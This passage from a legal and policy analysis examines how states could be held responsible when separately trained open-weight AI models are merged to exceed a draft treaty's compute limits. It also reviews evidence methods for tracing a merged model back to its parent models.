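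Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards if, and to the extent that, it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. The classic example is the 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, in which the Court held that the militants who seized the embassy were not acting for Iran at first, but that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. If E's government only praised the assembler's model, that would probably not amount to adoption, but it might if the government took the model over, ran it on government servers and presented it as the national model.

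Article 16 covers complicity and applies only when one state helps another commit a wrongful act. The helping state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper did it. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough or the helper must also intend to assist. Either way, Article 16 does not fit the basic case, because the assembler is not a state and the governments of A to D know nothing about the merge. If several governments planned a merge together, that would raise the separate problem of concerted action.

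### Due diligence and the climate opinion

The Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but held it responsible for failing to use its influence to try to prevent it. A state is likewise more likely to be responsible for a merged model because it failed to exercise due diligence than because the merging is attributed to it. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm or breaches by private actors under its jurisdiction. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own failure to act.

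Boutin similarly argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can incur responsibility before anyone uses a military AI system, if it fails to ensure that developers build the system in line with the state's obligations. She considers many of her arguments relevant outside the military too.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice set out the duty in detail in an advisory opinion on climate change. At the hearings, 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry a lot of weight in later disputes.

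Some states argued that they could not answer for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions because the companies' conduct was not attributable to them. The International Court of Justice replied that attribution is unnecessary, because a state can be responsible for its own failure to pass and enforce the rules needed to limit private emissions. That failure can include granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion.

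A state needs laws, an enforcement system and enough vigilance to make the system work. It must actively look for scientific information about the risk, and sometimes it must notify and consult other states. How much it must do depends on the circumstances. The Court expects more from states with greater resources, and from every state as the possible harm becomes more likely or more serious. But a state is not responsible simply because the harm happens anyway.

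The opinion also covers harm to which many states contribute. The Court did not accept what Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025) calls "drop in the bucket" arguments, in which several governments pointed to everyone else's emissions. Activities in different states can together create a significant risk even if each is insignificant alone, and states must assess how the activities under their jurisdiction might combine with others. An injured state can pursue any one responsible state without pursuing the rest.

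### How far the climate analogy goes

The part about cumulative effects fits the five-state case fairly well. The release in state D looked harmless by itself, but it was the one that made an over-limit merge possible. Contributions are also much easier to trace than emissions, because there are only four training runs, all on record.

Greenhouse gases, however, mix in the atmosphere without further human action, so a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the problem as soon as a factory emits it. The model from D contributes to a breach only if a stranger later merges it with the right other models, which makes it harder to describe the release itself as D's contribution to the breach.

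The climate duty also differs in that it comes partly from treaties and partly from custom, and the customary part requires a risk of significant harm to the environment. A compute limit would be a specific treaty duty. The other parties would have to show that the merged model's total compute exceeded the limit and that a state had failed in its duty to prevent this, but not that the model was dangerous. The Court confirms that a breach does not depend on damage.

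But a specific duty also protects states that comply with it. The Court considered that a state which fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith probably meets most of its customary duties, though not automatically all of them. States A to D could make a similar argument. They reported every run and got the inspectors' approval, and the agreement required nothing more before the release. Holding them responsible for the total would take a clear rule, because the agreement did not require them to calculate it.

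### What Article IV of the draft requires

The training ban in Article IV combines two promises, not to conduct runs above the limits and not to permit them.

The first promise appears to be absolute. If a government laboratory exceeds the limit, the state has breached the agreement, even if the laboratory's staff were careful. The second depends on what "permit" means. On the narrowest reading, a state permits only what it authorises or knowingly tolerates. On the broadest, it permits whatever it fails to stop, so a single undetected run is a breach. Due diligence is a standard between the two, under which a state permits a run if it did not take reasonable measures to prevent it.

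Due diligence is probably the right reading, though the draft does not say so. The 1941 *Trail Smelter* award, about a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in the United States, held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury of this kind in another state. The International Court of Justice begins its account of the modern duty of prevention with that award. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court read even an express undertaking to prevent genocide as a duty to make every reasonable effort, not to guarantee success.

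The stricter reading has some support. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". A guarantee might be workable for large training runs, which need chips that a government can find. It would make much less sense for merging, because no government can guarantee that nobody on its territory will average three downloaded files.

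Article IV also requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the technical body and to halt it if it is still going on. This suits a run that takes weeks, but a merge will normally be over before anyone discovers it, and the provision does not require the state to have the finished model removed. A summed count would need to be accompanied by a duty to do so.

### Could the rule on split research cover merging?

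Article VIII restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Its fourth paragraph, on help across borders, bars parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing, providing controlled chips or facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues say they made the list broad because people might split research between jurisdictions. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would be unambiguously responsible for preventing the activity under its own jurisdiction.

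This goes much further than Article 16 of the Commission's articles because it covers help to private people as well as to states and does not mention knowledge. A government grant for prohibited research would itself be a breach, even though it would not make the laboratory's work an act of the state.

Some work on merging may already come under Article VIII, whose restricted categories include training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". A laboratory that worked out how to split training that would exceed the limit into several lawful runs and merge the results would arguably be developing such a method. The technical body would then decide whether the research was prohibited or only subject to monitoring. But an assembler who applies a well-known averaging formula to public models is not doing research in any ordinary sense, and neither is a developer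 who releases a model.

States would have to change the paragraph before applying it to training and merging. It works for research because prohibited research is illegal in every party state, so each government can stop the part under its jurisdiction without knowing about the rest. In the five-state case, however, each training run is legal. If every government has to prevent only the illegal activity under its own jurisdiction, A to D have nothing to prevent, and stopping the merge depends entirely on E. If the rule instead banned all assistance to an over-limit merge, "publishing" could cover any release of open weights, because any weights might end up in such a merge.

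A version for merging would need a knowledge condition and a way for states to learn the total. Parties could agree to:

- refrain from knowingly helping anyone to make a merged model above the limit, whether with money, computing or weights
- require the pre-publication compute check of assemblers under their jurisdiction
- let the technical body give its compute figures to other parties as well as to assemblers
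- order the removal of an over-limit model when they learn of it, and tell the other parties

These terms are extrapolated from Article VIII and do not appear in the draft. Under them, A to D could still approve lawful releases, but a government that knew what a release was for could no longer avoid responsibility by citing the size of its own developer's training run.

### Applying the rules to the five states

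With a summed count but no further duties of this kind, the likely results in the basic case are as follows.

| State | What happened there | What could make the state answer | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Base model trained and released | Helping to conceal or misreport the run | No breach |
| B and C | Post-training and release | The same | No breach |
| D | Post-training and the last release | Ignoring clear signs of a planned merge | Probably no breach |
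| E | The merge | Having no rule against it, or doing nothing once informed | Depends on what E did |

State D is the most borderline case among the home states. Its regulator could have made the same calculation as its developer, and the climate opinion supports expecting states to consider cumulative effects. But D could hardly have refused a lawful release over a possibility, so its diligence would consist of passing the information on.

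The technical body was better placed than any of the home states to see the total, because it had the reports on all four runs. Inspectors represent their governments, so their approval is an act of the United States and China, but approving a run below the limit does not breach any obligation. The technical body itself falls outside the rules on state responsibility, because the Commission's 2001 articles do not cover international organisations.

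Before the merge, reasonable care would require State E to have a law applying the limit to merged models and someone to enforce it. If E had both and the assembler broke the law anyway, E has probably done enough, because it could not have detected a merge that needed no monitored chips. If E had never legislated, it has probably breached the agreement, because Article IV requires parties to "ban and prohibit" what exceeds the limit. Limited resources might excuse E from running a sophisticated monitoring programme, but not from passing a law.

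Once another state tells E about the model, E can no longer defend itself by saying it did not know. E would have to report to the technical body, and it should also investigate and try to get the model taken down. It would not breach its duty merely because copies survived elsewhere.

### If E is not a party

A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. If E stayed outside the agreement, its failure to stop the merge would not breach Article IV, and there would be no obligation to which the general rules on responsibility could apply.

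The climate analogy fails almost completely here, because there is no sign of a customary limit on training compute that could bind E. The Court held that states outside the climate treaties still have customary duties, so the United States, as Foster notes, does not escape them by leaving the Paris Agreement. An uncooperative non-party also has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with custom. A customary limit on compute might develop if nearly all states adopted one and came to regard it as binding on everyone, but that would take time.

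E would still have the general duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights, which the Court stated in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949. That duty could apply if E knew that a group was preparing a merged model to attack another country's power grid. But the wrong would then lie in the attack, regardless of whether the model had exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

E's absence from the agreement would also make it harder to hold the other states responsible. Under Article 16, a state is complicit only if the state it helps commits a wrongful act. If E's own government merged the weights as a non-party, it would breach no limit, so A would not be complicit even if A's government had sent the weights for that purpose. Article I of the draft requires parties not to impede reasonable measures against superintelligence development in non-party states, but A would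 breach it only if the merge counted as such development and A obstructed those measures.

The draft's main peaceful means of pressuring non-parties is to deny them AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that the parties could also stop non-parties from renting chips or using AI models online. These measures would not hinder an assembler much, because merging models hardly requires chips and the draft does not restrict the release of weights to non-parties.

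### If the developer in B rents chips in C

Suppose the developer in B trains its model in a data centre in C, where the chips and inspectors are. Article IV applies to any entity within a state's "jurisdiction" but does not define the term. States often regulate what their companies do abroad, so both B and C probably have duties.

If the run is lawful, the main danger is confusion about who reports it. Each government might leave it to the other, or both might report it and a careless total would count it twice. A merge of the models from B and C totals 9.8×10^23 FLOP, but counting B's run twice would make the total appear to be 1.07×10^24, which is over the limit.

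Two states can be responsible for the same unlawful training run. If the developer secretly used 2×10^23 FLOP, twice the post-training limit, on 1,000 H100s in C, the run would take a little over two days, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP. C should have been monitoring that cluster continuously, and B should have regulated the company. Each state could be in breach for its own failure. As the International Law Commission explains, one state's responsibility does not rule out another's for the same events.

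If B were not a party, C alone would have duties under the agreement. The draft lets people in non-party states rent chips in party states, on the reasoning that the chips are still monitored there.

### If a government releases or merges the model

If a government institute in A had trained and released the base model, its conduct would certainly be attributable to A. A would still not be in breach, because the institute's run was below the limit and had approval, and the draft does not forbid a state to publish weights.

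The result changes if A's government released the model because E's government, also a party, had asked for it so that E could make a merged model above the limit. If the summed count treated the merge as a training run above the limit, E would have breached its promise not to conduct such runs, and A would be responsible under Article 16 for knowingly helping, even though A's own training run was lawful.

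If a government institute in E did the merge without any such arrangement, E could no longer use reasonable care as a defence. If the institute's staff had relied on a wrong compute figure for one of the parent models, that would probably not excuse E under Article IV, although the other parties would have good reason to treat it more leniently.

### What follows from a breach

Under the general rules, a state must stop a continuing breach and may have to give assurances that it will not happen again, even if the breach caused no harm. To get compensation, a claimant must show that it suffered damage and that the damage has a sufficiently direct and certain link to the breach. No state could therefore claim compensation for a merged model that exceeds the limit but causes no damage. If the model did cause damage, the claimant would have to link the damage to E's failure to regulate, which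 is harder than linking it to the model.

Under the draft's own procedure, a party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can require more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and takes such decisions by consensus, so it presumably could not find against either country without that country's agreement. The general rules would probably remain available in that situation, because the Court held in the climate opinion that a treaty's own compliance procedure displaces them only if the parties clearly intended that.

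The draft's protective actions, which can include military force as a last resort, require credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, but they do not require that the state be responsible. A government that had met all its duties could therefore face action on its territory because of what a private assembler did there. This is especially problematic for a non-party, because the agreement cannot take away its rights under the UN Charter. Force against E would need a justification under the Charter, and a modest merged model would be very unlikely to provide one.

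States could agree to liability without fault, so that victims could be compensated without having to prove which government had been careless. The 1972 Space Liability Convention does this for damage that space objects cause on the ground. Its "launching states" include the state that launches or commissions the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used, and a victim's state can claim the full amount from any of them. An AI version might cover the states where the parent models were trained and the state where they were merged. But state A would then be liable for harm from anything that strangers built with its developer's model, and its simplest protection would be to forbid open releases. A narrower version, limited to the state where the assembler works and states that knowingly helped, would put the cost on governments that could have done something about the merge.

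## When could separate releases be treated as one training effort?

In the basic five-state case, the developers work alone and a stranger later merges their models. The same weights could also come from developers in B, C and D who follow each other's work and keep their models compatible, without promising each other anything. Or these developers might agree in advance who will train which part, because they want one model that no single lawful run could produce. The training compute is the same in all three cases, so any legal difference has to come from what the participants knew and agreed to.

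The total compute used in a joint plan also has no natural limit. One base run of 9.9×10^23 FLOP and ten post-training runs of 9.9×10^22 FLOP each stay within the draft agreement's limits, but together they use 1.98×10^24 FLOP, almost twice the limit for a single training run. The merged model would probably be weaker than one trained in a single run of that size, but partners who design their parts to fit together can expect a better result from merging than developers who don't coordinate.

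### Concerted action between states

The general rules on state responsibility cover a state that helps or directs another, but have no article on states that pursue a plan together. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, propose one. Under their Principle 7, a state shares responsibility if five conditions hold:

1. It acts in concert with another state, which means that each takes part in a course of conduct "with a view to achieving agreed goals".
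2. The other state commits an internationally wrongful act.
3. The first state knew or should have known the circumstances of that act.
4. The act would also have been wrongful if the first state had committed it.
5. The conduct of both contributes to an indivisible injury, one that nobody can divide up by cause.

The states need to coordinate, but an informal understanding is enough, and the shared goal can be lawful. Nollkaemper and colleagues give the example of the 2016 statement in which EU members and Turkey agreed to end irregular migration from Turkey. The goal was lawful, but pursuing it put more pressure on a Greek asylum system already known to violate human rights. By the same reasoning, governments that agreed to build a shared medical model would be acting in concert even if none wanted to exceed a compute limit.

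Principle 6 covers aid or assistance and has the same conditions as Principle 7 on knowledge and on the helper's own obligations. It does not require the helper to intend the wrongful act, because intent can be impossible to prove when governments act in secret. The main difference is that aid must contribute to the wrongful act to a certain degree, whereas a state acts in concert as soon as it takes part in the common course of conduct. A government that only helped decide which country would train which skill might therefore fall under Principle 7 but not Principle 6.

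Two of the conditions fit a compute limit poorly. First, a state must commit a wrongful act, and none does if the limit counts each training run separately. Second, Nollkaemper and colleagues define injury as material or non-material damage and exclude the mere breach of an obligation. Five governments that jointly exceeded a limit would therefore share responsibility under Principle 7 only if the model caused damage, though each could still be held responsible for its own breach. If damage followed, every government that shared responsibility would owe full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and one that paid could recover money from the others.

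The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* are scholarship, not law. They came from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, and their drafters presented them at a UN side event in November 2019. Nollkaemper and colleagues acknowledge that the International Law Commission's articles have no provision on concerted action and that court rulings on it are rare. They rely partly on a remark by James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on state responsibility, that the victim of a "common adventure" can usually recover its whole loss from either participant. They also take a rule that stops states from using an international organisation to escape their obligations and extend it to states working through one another. In an October 2019 version, the drafters wrote that the principles "adjust" existing rules, but in the published version they called them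 interpretive.

Several lawyers have criticised the project. Murray (2021) points out that it relies on analogies with domestic law, both for concerted action and for making each participant liable for the whole, although commentators generally advise against such borrowing. Gasbarri, in *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), argues that the established rules give simpler answers and that making injury part of the definition of shared responsibility gains nothing. Chimni, writing from the perspective of developing countries, attributes the principles' limitations to their drafters' failure to challenge the Commission's articles. Gasbarri's point about injury matters most for a compute limit, which is meant to stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone.

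### How domestic law recognises a common plan

National and EU law have dealt with conduct split into parts for much longer. Three sets of rules are useful here because each has to distinguish a plan from a coincidence.

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers avoid the report by breaking a larger sum into smaller deposits, which is known as structuring. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Structured transactions*, prohibits structuring, attempting to structure or helping to structure transactions for the purpose of evading the report. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the US bank regulators' joint council, the definition covers people acting alone or together, at one or more banks, on one or more days and with any amounts, even if no single deposit exceeds $10,000.

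The deposits are unlawful because of their purpose, which the amounts alone do not prove. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and the same amount on Wednesday, the bank should look into the account's history before concluding anything. Consecutively numbered money orders in the same handwriting, in batches that each total less than the reporting amount, are a stronger sign.

The draft agreement has a similar weakness even without a merge. The developer in B could split its run of 9×10^22 FLOP into ten runs of 9×10^21, each below the reporting threshold. The draft does not define when successive runs on the same model count as one training run. A rule like the one on structuring would cover both a developer that split its run and a group that divided the work.

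US securities law instead adds up the holdings of investors who act as a group. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's shares generally has to disclose it. Three investors with 2% each would not have to disclose their holdings separately, but if they act together in acquiring, holding or disposing of the shares, the law treats them as one person with 6%. Congress added this rule to stop investors from pooling their influence while each stayed below the 5% threshold.

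In the Federal Register (2023), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explained when investors count as a group. They need no express agreement, but the evidence must show at least an informal arrangement or coordination towards a common purpose. Similar actions are not conclusive on their own, and coincidental contact is not enough. Courts have relied on signs such as coordinated purchases, strategy meetings and attempts to recruit others. The SEC says a group may also form when a large investor privately tells others about a forthcoming disclosure to get them to buy shares, and they buy as a direct result.

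EU competition law faces a harder problem, because companies in a market with few sellers often change their prices together without any contact. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination, short of an agreement, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A company may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, but it may not use direct or indirect contact to influence their future conduct or reveal its own.

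The Court applied this distinction strictly in 1993, in a case about wood pulp. Producers had announced similar prices at similar times, but the Court held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation. The similar prices could also be explained by the openness of the pulp market and its small number of large sellers. In 1999, in a case against the Italian chemicals company Anic, the Court held that a company in a common plan is responsible for what the others do if it meant to contribute to the shared objective and either knew of their conduct or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

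### Splitting under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues included several provisions against splitting, mostly to stop people from hiding chips. Article V(3) forbids parties to disperse, conceal or reassign chips to avoid the duty to keep clusters above 16 H100s in declared facilities. Smaller sets of chips may stay outside these facilities, but their owners must not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they are networked to work on a task together. If three laboratories trained one model simultaneously over the internet, their chips could therefore count as a single cluster.

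A merge does not require such a connection. The laboratories can train months apart, on chips that never exchange data, and combine only the finished weights. In the joint plan, all the large clusters are in declared facilities and inspectors have approved every run, so nobody has dispersed or concealed any chips.

Article VIII(1)(b) restricts research on distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. The same clause bans methods designed to evade the thresholds. Neither provision covers a joint plan that relies on ordinary post-training and a well-known averaging formula.

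The draft also controls transfers of chips much more tightly than transfers of weights. A party must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, even within one country, and wait for its approval. No similar rule applies to weights. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 40-gigabyte file that a developer can send abroad in an afternoon.

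Two other powers in the draft could help if the authorities knew about a plan. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so the technical body could leave out techniques used mainly to prepare models for merging. This would not stop plans that rely on ordinary post-training. The American and Chinese inspectors can also withhold approval from a run, and the draft does not restrict their reasons, so they could refuse the run in D once they learned its purpose.

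### Germany's military schools in the Soviet Union

Governments have split up forbidden weapons work before. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles denied Germany an air force and forbade it to make or import tanks. In the 1920s the German army moved some of this work to the Soviet Union. It opened a flying school at Lipetsk in 1925 and began teaching at the Kama tank school, near Kazan, in 1929. Lipetsk used Dutch Fokker fighters, while German companies built prototype tanks under the cover name "tractors" and shipped them to Kama. The Soviet army received training and access to German technology in return. Both schools closed in 1933.

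The treaty banned Germany from importing tanks, but it did not stop officers who had learned to use them, or engineers with test results, from returning to Germany. Merging is similar in that weights carry the results of training to a country where the training never took place.

Versailles had a clause against moving military work abroad, Article 179, which forbade Germany to send military missions to other countries and required it to prevent its nationals from leaving to give military instruction there. The clause did not stop the schools, which stayed open for more than six years after the *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the secret cooperation in December 1926. A similar clause in a compute agreement would also depend on enforcement.

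The comparison has limits. The German army directed its side of the project, so the conduct was plainly Germany's, while the developers in the five-state case are private. The German work was forbidden from the start, but each training run in the joint plan is lawful and reported. The Soviet Union was not a party to Versailles, so even under a rule like Principle 7 it would not have shared responsibility for Germany's breach of that treaty. Finally, a school needed buildings, aircraft and years of work, which outsiders could find, whereas a merge can be finished in minutes.

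### A test for one training effort

None of these rules settles when several training runs should count as one. The following test is an inference from them, and an agreement would have to adopt it expressly. The runs would count as a single run if:

1. **Common plan:** the participants agreed, formally or informally, to train models so that someone could combine their weights into one.
2. **Knowledge:** each participant knew or should have known that the planned runs would together exceed a limit.
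3. **Contribution:** each participant carried out a run, supplied weights for the plan, did the merging or gave other substantial help.
4. **Combined total:** the participants' runs, each counted once, exceeded that limit.

The same rule should apply to one developer who plans several runs alone, so that a large company isn't allowed to do something that a group of small ones can't.

Unlike the rule against structuring cash deposits, the test does not require an intent to evade the limit. Small cash deposits are so common that purpose is needed to pick out the suspicious ones. Agreements to divide large training runs are much rarer, and developers who ignored the total would create the same risk as those who set out to evade the limit. The phrase "should have known" comes from Principle 7 and is suitable for holding states responsible and for ordering work to stop. Before sending anyone to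 prison, a national court should require proof that the person actually knew.

Only the participants' own runs count. This keeps out the compute behind a base model whose developer had nothing to do with the plan, just as the draft already allows limited post-training of older models without counting their original training. Both of the draft's limits would then apply to the group:

| Who is in the plan | Post-training total (limit 10^23) | Total of all their runs (limit 10^24) | Result |
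| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 9×10^22 | 8.9×10^23 | Within both limits |
| B and C | 1.8×10^23 | 1.8×10^23 | Over the post-training limit |
| B, C and D | 2.7×10^23 | 2.7×10^23 | Over the post-training limit |
| A, B, C and D | 2.7×10^23 | 1.07×10^24 | Over both limits |
| Three developers who train from scratch | None | 1.2×10^24 | Over the training limit |

Under this test, unlike a summed count for every merged model, the breach happens during training. If the developers of B and C have a joint plan and B is trained first, the group reaches the post-training limit when C's developer is only a ninth of the way through its run, on monitored chips and before there is anything to merge. Even if the merge takes place in a state outside the agreement, the developers inside the agreement have already broken the limit.

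The disadvantage is that a group could break the limit but never merge its models. Holding the group responsible anyway is defensible, since the rule on structuring also covers attempts, but an abandoned plan should carry a lighter penalty.

### Applying the test

Developers who release weights independently have no common plan, so each is responsible only for its own training run. The states where they trained have no over-limit run to prevent. The test also does not apply to the assembler in E, which did no training and had no partners. Whether the assembler or E is responsible would still depend on whether the agreement used a summed count for merged models.

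An agreement could therefore adopt this test alone and leave strangers' merges lawful. That would permit the many harmless merges, but it would also let an assembler search for parent models with complementary skills, as Sakana did. Regulators worried about that would also need the summed count and the check before publication.

Compatible releases are harder to judge. The developers in B, C and D may all use A's architecture because A's model is popular, and each may choose a speciality that the others have not covered. They are adapting to one another, as companies in a small market do. *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* calls conduct interdependent when one actor's behaviour depends on or encourages another's, and notes that interdependent conduct need not be concerted. On these facts, neither the developers nor their states should be responsible for the total. An assembler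 who merges the models without an arrangement with the developers is in the same position as the stranger in the basic case.

Separate releases could be treated as one training effort if the developers privately exchange unpublished training plans and divide the skills among themselves so that the results can go into one model. They would then have a common plan, even if they never signed anything or named someone to assemble the model. A developer could also start a common plan by privately telling others about a forthcoming base model to get them to train matching parts for a merge. If the others trained those parts as a direct result, the case would resemble the SEC's example of the investor who tips off other buyers.

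If a joint plan meets the test, every participating developer should be responsible for the whole breach, not just for its share of the compute. The developer in D could not use the fact that it supplied only 8% of the total as a defense. An assembler who was part of the plan would also be responsible, even if it did no training. If the developer in A only published its base model and knew nothing of the plan, it would not be a participant.

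*The duality of shared responsibility* points out that sharing responsibility can close gaps when several actors work together, but can also spread it so thinly that nobody can tell who is responsible for what. Making each participant fully responsible also avoids this problem. Full responsibility may be harsh on minor participants, so fines should still reflect what each one did. Authorities could also halt unfinished training runs and order the participants to withhold the weights.

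Each state's responsibility depends on its part in the plan. A government that joined the plan and had its own institute carry out one of the runs would break its promise not to conduct training above the limit. If the merged model then caused damage, Principle 7 would support a claim against each participating government for the full amount. A government that knew nothing about its private developers' plan would be responsible only for any lack of due diligence. If E had not joined the agreement, it would have no duty under the test, but member states that took part would still be responsible.

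### Telling a plan from open-source cooperation

Developers with no joint plan often do things that could look like evidence of one. They build on the same base model, use the same file formats, discuss which skills are missing and publish recipes for combining their work. Someone who writes on a forum that a good Malay model would be useful for merging is, in a loose sense, recruiting others. If acts like these could make developers responsible for strangers' training, many would stop talking to one another or releasing weights.

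Investors had a similar worry about the SEC's proposal to rewrite its group rule. The SEC did not adopt that part of the proposal and instead answered specific questions in the Federal Register. Shareholders do not form a group merely by exchanging views, meeting a company's management together or announcing how they will vote. They come much closer to forming one when they commit to act together, for instance by signing a voting agreement.

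The technical body could publish similar answers for developers, confirming that nobody joins a plan merely by releasing weights, code or merging recipes to everyone, using a common format, or discussing which models combine well. This would not protect developers who promise to train a particular part of a joint model or privately agree to keep each run just below a limit.

The test could also ignore runs below 10^22 FLOP, unless someone had split a larger run to get under that level. This would leave out nearly all hobbyists. Developers who were unsure could ask the technical body for a ruling before they started, and those with a safe joint project could apply for one of the exemptions the draft already allows. The authorities should have to prove that there was a plan, and a developer who left it and reported it before the group reached the limit should not be responsible for what the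 others did next. EU competition law similarly allows a company that attended a cartel meeting to escape responsibility by publicly distancing itself from the cartel.

A completely open project can still meet the test. If ten universities publicly agreed to each train one part of an over-limit model, they would have a common plan. Their openness should reduce any penalty, but the limit would still apply.

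Developers who coordinated only through public announcements, with no commitments to one another, would probably escape a finding that they acted together, much as the pulp producers did. But the inspectors could also read the announcements and withhold approval from the next training run.

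## What evidence could show a merged model's origins and any coordination behind it?

An authority that uses a summed count has to find out which models went into a merge. To treat separate training runs as one effort, it also has to show that the developers had a common plan. It can often identify the parent models from the merged model's weights, but the weights provide very little evidence of any agreement between the developers.

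### How to recognise a relative

Separately trained networks order their internal units differently, which spoils averages of their weights but also makes related models easy to recognise. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position, whereas in independent models the pairing is random. With only ten units, a random pairing would match all ten positions about once in 3.6 million tries (10!), and real layers have thousands of units.

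Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. Someone could defeat the test by shuffling the units after training, which doesn't change the model's output. A second version, which realigns the units first, still separated related from unrelated pairs, but its error rate is no longer mathematically guaranteed.

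These tests count two models as related even if they only share an ancestor, so the models from B and C would match each other although neither was made from the other. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to work out which of two related models came first by comparing both with a third relative. In the earlier example, the base model is (2.0, 5.0), the legal model is (2.4, 5.0) and the medical model is (2.0, 4.6). Suppose the base and legal models are the two being tested. From the base model, the directions to the other two models are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the legal model, the cosine is about 0.71, because the direction to its sibling, the medical model, points partly back towards the base model. Of the two models being tested, the one with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

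With one extra related model for comparison, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models. When Li and colleagues tested it on merges of two siblings, it correctly placed the merged model as a descendant of the shared ancestor 95.7% to 97.0% of the time, but it does not identify which siblings were merged. It was less accurate at telling a parent from a sibling (82.4%).

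### Recovering the recipe of a merge

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reverses the arithmetic of merging. In the toy example, the merged model is (2.2, 4.8), which differs from the base by (0.2, −0.2). The legal model's change was (0.4, 0) and the medical model's was (0, −0.4), so only half of each change adds up to that difference. For a real model, modelDNA samples about half a million weights of each type, always at the same positions, and looks for the parents' shares that leave the smallest error. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

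Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against three models with published origins. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three parents, the method estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It also recovered most of the layer-by-layer recipe of a second merge. The third model was a descendant of Monarch-7B, not a new merge, and the method assigned it entirely to Monarch. In a separate test of ordinary descent, modelDNA found the right parent for all 13 models and produced no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are good, but the samples were small.

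The method can only identify models that an investigator lists as candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent off the list, the fit assigned 44% to a grandparent. A missing parent matters a lot under a compute limit. In the five-state case, an investigator who overlooked the model from D would conclude that the merge was lawful.

An unexplained part of the weights should be a sign that a parent model is missing from the analysis. If the three post-trained models had made equally large and unrelated changes, leaving out D's model would leave about 58% of the merged model's distance from the base unexplained. This figure comes from the geometry of a plain average, not from an experiment. But a little training after the merge would also leave something unexplained. To decide whether a model is a merge at all, modelDNA measures how much of the error a second parent removes. The score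 is near 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge with later training, but an ordinary sibling that nobody merged can score 0.25 by chance. An assembler could therefore make a merge harder to detect by training the model further.

Monarch-7B fell below the cut-off of 0.30, so modelDNA classified it as ambiguous despite correctly recovering each parent's share. Two of the parents were nearly identical, and the merging method had added random noise. Bin Adil and Aamir accept such misses to avoid false accusations, and they describe a match as consistent with descent, not as proof of it. Comparing weights doesn't help with distillation, because the student model shares no weights with its teacher.

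### If investigators cannot see the weights

Investigators can test for a merged model's origins even if its assembler keeps the weights private and offers the model only as an online service. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and several unrelated models, and count how often the suspect's next token matches that of each other model. They infer descent only if the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any unrelated model.

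In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the true matches, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Adding prompts uncovered more relatives but also produced more false matches, because models trained on similar data can behave alike without being related. When Li and colleagues ran the method on their own collection, it missed 14 of 160 related pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing a suspect with 100,000 unrelated models would produce about 40 false matches. A match from such a wide search would justify further investigation, but not a penalty.

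*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a trial on 70 merged variants of Meta's Llama-3-8B and concludes that its fingerprint can work even when only part of the base model survives. Such a fingerprint could link a merged model to A's base model, but it would not show whether the models from B, C and D were in it.

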